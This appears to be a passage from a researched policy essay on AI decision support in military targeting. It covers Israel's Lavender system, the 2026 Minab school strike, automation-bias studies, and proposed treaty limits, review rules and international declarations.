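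On the officers' account, the army broke the duty to do everything feasible to verify its targets. A one-in-ten chance of error does not make an attack unlawful by itself, because soldiers often act on worse information. But the reviewers had raw intelligence and time to read it, since the army was waiting for the men to come home. The army's defenders could argue that analysts were scarce in the first weeks of a large war, but that shortage resulted partly from the army's decision to attack thousands of junior militants in their homes. The officers also described a standing allowance of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, which the army denies. A fixed allowance would replace the judgement that proportionality requires for each attack.

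Senior officers would bear most of the responsibility. The reviewer who approved a strike could be held responsible for it, but the commanders who approved the lists knew the sampled error rate and set the pace of the work. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, superiors are also liable if they knew or had reason to know of their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. Israel, as a state, would be responsible for the unlawful acts of its forces. The International Criminal Court has jurisdiction over crimes committed in Gaza because Palestine is a member, although Israel is not. No court is known to have tried anyone over Lavender.

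### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli strikes on Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. Iranian authorities recorded 168 deaths, more than 110 of them children, according to Wan and colleagues. The building had once been part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guards naval base but had been a school for over a decade.

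The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary US military investigation had found the United States responsible. Defense Intelligence Agency data still labelled the building a military target. An analyst had questioned the label as early as 2019, but officials kept revalidating the target, according to Senator Tim Kaine's letter to the defence secretary (Kaine, 2026). The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the analyst's note went unnoticed because the intelligence databases were not connected.

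In July 2026 CNN added that the targeting platform had contained alerts about old intelligence. Three sources said that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck it, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If this is right, the software gave useful warnings that people overrode.

The origin of the mistake is fairly clear, but AI's role is still disputed. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites former military officials who blamed outdated records that people had compiled and fed into Maven. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, quotes a Ukrainian drone maker who also thought the missile had simply flown to the coordinates it was given, though he had no inside knowledge. Wan and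 colleagues put more weight on the speed of the process and on people deferring to the algorithm.

The evidence supports the former officials' account of where the error came from, since the wrong label predated the war by years, but it does not show that AI was harmless. Software that turns a thousand records into strike plans in a day leaves people less time to question each record, even if every plan matches its record. The Pentagon has not disclosed whether Maven or Claude put the school on that day's list, or how long anyone spent reviewing it. It could probably determine both from its logs.

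The official inquiry has moved slowly. Within a week, analysts had completed two stages of the usual damage assessment, which showed that the United States had hit the school. By July, leaders had still not ordered the third stage, a wider review of the intelligence, according to CNN (Cohen). AP (2026) reported that more than 120 days had passed without a final account.

The first report came from a UN fact-finding mission, which in September 2026 found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in Minab and in a strike on a sports hall in the town of Lamerd (Le Poidevin (2026), in *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*). Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, notes that the mission rejected the explanation that a missile meant for the naval base had hit the school by accident. The mission concluded that US forces had aimed at the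 building, and it classified the strike as an indiscriminate attack. This is consistent with the American finding, because a crew working from an incorrect target list would also aim at the building.

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. The argument is strong because the target was a fixed building, public information showed that it was a school, and the attackers chose the day the war began. The officer who authorised the strike might reasonably have trusted a target that others had validated many times. But the duty also covers those who plan attacks, including the officials who maintained the target list and anyone who waived the checks.

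Convicting any of these people would be hard. Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports that the UN investigators thought US forces had acted recklessly. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but the International Criminal Court's statute generally requires intent and knowledge. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined that court, so American military courts are the most likely place for a trial.

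*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan, one on a hospital in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and one in 2021 that killed ten civilians. The United States called both strikes tragic, and nobody faced criminal charges for either, so the lack of accountability is older than AI targeting.

### Deference to machine advice

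A person's approval is a real check only to the extent that people reject bad advice from a machine. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook and colleagues showed volunteers a rapid series of images and asked whether one of the images showed an enemy or a civilian. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and the volunteers chose again before deciding whether to fire. When the robot disagreed, they usually changed their minds. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

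Expertise somewhat reduces people's tendency to rely too much on software's advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read breast scans with suggestions that they believed came from AI. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were right 82% of the time when it was correct and 46% when it was wrong. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI slightly distrusted it, people who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance faded among those who knew more.

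None of these experiments tested officers choosing real targets, where mistakes would kill people. Random advice is also a poor model of software that is usually right. If a system is right 90% of the time and an officer's own 20-second impression is right 70% of the time, telling her to trust her impression would lead to three times as many mistakes as telling her to follow the system. She needs information that the software did not have, or time to read the evidence behind its recommendation.

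Armies also publish little about how accurate their systems are. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in one US Army corps correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time. Those figures are old for this technology, and tanks are easier to recognise than members of an armed group.

### What a ban could name

At a UN meeting in June 2026, delegates discussed several options, including a legally binding ban on the use of AI in targeting systems (Klare 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*). A treaty would have to define the banned software, but the same program can locate an enemy battery and track supply lorries. The Pentagon's Maven system has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data (Croxton 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). More than 100,000 personnel use it (Harper 2026, *More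 than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), and most of them probably never choose a target.

If the drafters defined the software by its purpose, as the Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons, a ban on software intended to help select targets would also cover a ship's computer that ranks incoming missiles and programs that protect civilians. Some targeting experts want software to compare every proposed target with public maps and flag anomalies for a person to check, according to The Decoder. Such a program might have saved the children in Minab, but the ban would forbid it unless the drafters wrote an exception.

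Drafters could instead ban a single function. A ban on automated nuclear launch is the easiest to word, because it need only require that a person make every decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of that decision. Like the ban on blinding lasers, this one would require governments to give up little, since few leaders want a computer to start a nuclear war. But nobody could inspect the command systems, and the rule would not cover warning software that wrongly reports incoming missiles to a president with only minutes to respond.

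Governments at the UN disagree even about this function. In November 2025 a General Assembly committee approved a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. It called on nuclear-armed states to ensure that humans keep ultimate control over the use of nuclear weapons. The United States voted against it, according to Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025).

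A ban on targeting people by algorithmic score would address Lavender more directly. The European Union's AI Act exempts military systems but contains a civilian model for such a ban. It forbids software that predicts, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime. In a military treaty, the word "solely" would create a large loophole, because an army could claim that an officer's 20-second glance made the decision partly human. Without that word, the ban might forbid ordinary intelligence work, since analysts have long inferred membership in armed groups from people's contacts and movements.

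A narrower ban, in effect a conduct rule, would let software suggest people for investigation but forbid an attack unless evidence other than the software's score showed that the person was a lawful target. Armies could keep their databases, and disputes would be about the evidence for each attack.

### Testing limits on how people use the software

Other rules would regulate the people who review the software's suggestions. The table shows how five possible rules would apply to the two cases, assuming the Lavender officers' account and the press reports on Minab are true.

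| Rule | Effect on Lavender | Effect in Minab | How an army could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty minutes' review for each target | Raises total review time from 206 hours to 18,500 | Little, if the reviewer sees only the old record | Leave the file open and do something else |
| At most 16 targets a day for each reviewer | Slows the strikes to the pace of the available analysts | More chance that someone asks why a record is old | Appoint untrained reviewers |
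| Confirmation from evidence the software did not use | Reviewers must read other intelligence | A recent photograph or public map shows a school | Count two reports from one origin as separate evidence |
| Sealed record of each recommendation and review | Shows how long officers spent on each name | Shows who dismissed the alerts | Refuse to release the records |
| No attack on a person based on a score alone | Forbids the reported practice | None | Describe the score as a database entry |

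A minimum review time for each recommended target would take little enough staff time to be realistic. A hundred analysts working eight hours a day could spend half an hour on each of the 37,000 names in a little over three weeks. The minimum would have to be much longer than the five seconds that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed for autonomous engagements, since the officers' reported 20 seconds would meet that standard. It would also need an exception for defence against incoming fire, and armies would be tempted to stretch that exception.

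A cap on strikes per reviewer is harder to fake than a minimum review time because an investigator can compare the number of strikes with the number of qualified staff. Adding a second reviewer, as The Cove suggests for riskier strikes, works only if the two judge independently. If each catches half of the mistakes, one reviewer would reduce 3,700 wrongly marked people to 1,850, and two would reduce them to 925. If both defer to the software's score, the second adds almost nothing.

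Asking reviewers to record their own opinion before they see the software's may not be enough, since Holbrook's volunteers gave their own answer first and most still changed it. An army could also plant known mistakes among the recommendations and count how many its reviewers catch, much as airports project images of fake weapons onto baggage scanners. This would measure how well they review instead of how long they take, though outsiders would still have to trust the army's figures.

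Record-keeping is more practical for decision support than for autonomous drones, because the software runs on servers that survive the attack and jamming at the front cannot erase their logs. The Cove proposes that units record the model, its confidence, any doubts about its training data and the steps people took to verify the target. The army could seal these records with a hash, as in the scheme for drones. They would be more useful than a rule that only sets a review time, because a court could see what information the officer had and how she used it.

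A record helps only if somebody has the authority and staff to read it. The Intercept (2026) reports that the Pentagon cut its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence from 40 staff to nine during 2025 and scrapped a database of civilian harm. The Pentagon's office for the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, the month the Iran war began (Oliverio 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). A treaty would need to name an outside body that could request the records after a disputed strike. Governments would resist, because the records would reveal their intelligence sources.

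A legal review before an army fields the software could set limits like these, but lawyers have not settled whether Article 36 covers decision support. The Cove adds that an army may need a new review whenever a supplier updates or replaces the model, since the new version may make different mistakes.

### Declarations and understandings

No treaty deals specifically with AI decision support. Governments have instead made political declarations, mostly through the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands began in 2023. About sixty countries endorsed each of the first two summit documents, according to Horowitz and Kahn in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*. At the third summit, held in Spain in February 2026, only 35 countries endorsed the document, and the United States and China did not.

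The REAIM documents are not enforceable, and Horowitz and Kahn describe their commitments, such as using AI in ways that comply with IHL, as common sense. The Political Declaration of 2023, a separate American initiative, is also voluntary. These documents may help smaller armies write their own rules, but they set no review times and require no records, so they provided no test to apply to Lavender or Minab.

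The UN's work on military AI beyond autonomous weapons is more recent than its work on those weapons. In a 2024 resolution, the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. He received submissions from only 31 states, compared with 73 for a similar report on autonomous weapons, according to Bruun and colleagues. In his report, he recommended a dedicated process open to all states.

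In December 2025 the Assembly voted 167 to 5 for a three-day exchange of views. The United States, which had supported the 2024 resolution, voted against this one, as did Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. Klare quotes the American objection to a regime of "centralized control over a critical technology". The resolution contained no such controls, so the United States was objecting to where the talks might lead.

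That exchange took place in Geneva in June 2026, and the United States did not attend. Participants discussed a ban, information exchanges, and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia opposed any binding measure. The participants largely agreed only that they should keep talking, and South Korea's ambassador suggested that governments prepare options for the General Assembly that autumn.

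After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks contained this. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports China's account, which was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". An understanding between the two leading military AI powers could matter more than a declaration neither has signed. But a person was involved in every strike that the Lavender officers described, so human involvement alone is too weak a standard.

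Anthropic sought contractual assurances that the US government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions. According to The Cove, the government ended the company's federal contract on 27 February 2026, the day before the Iran strikes. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal court in California temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and ruled in August that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic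 asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November. The Pentagon had planned to move all its classified AI work to other companies' models by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). A supplier can restrict only customers who accept its conditions, and the Pentagon could find other suppliers.
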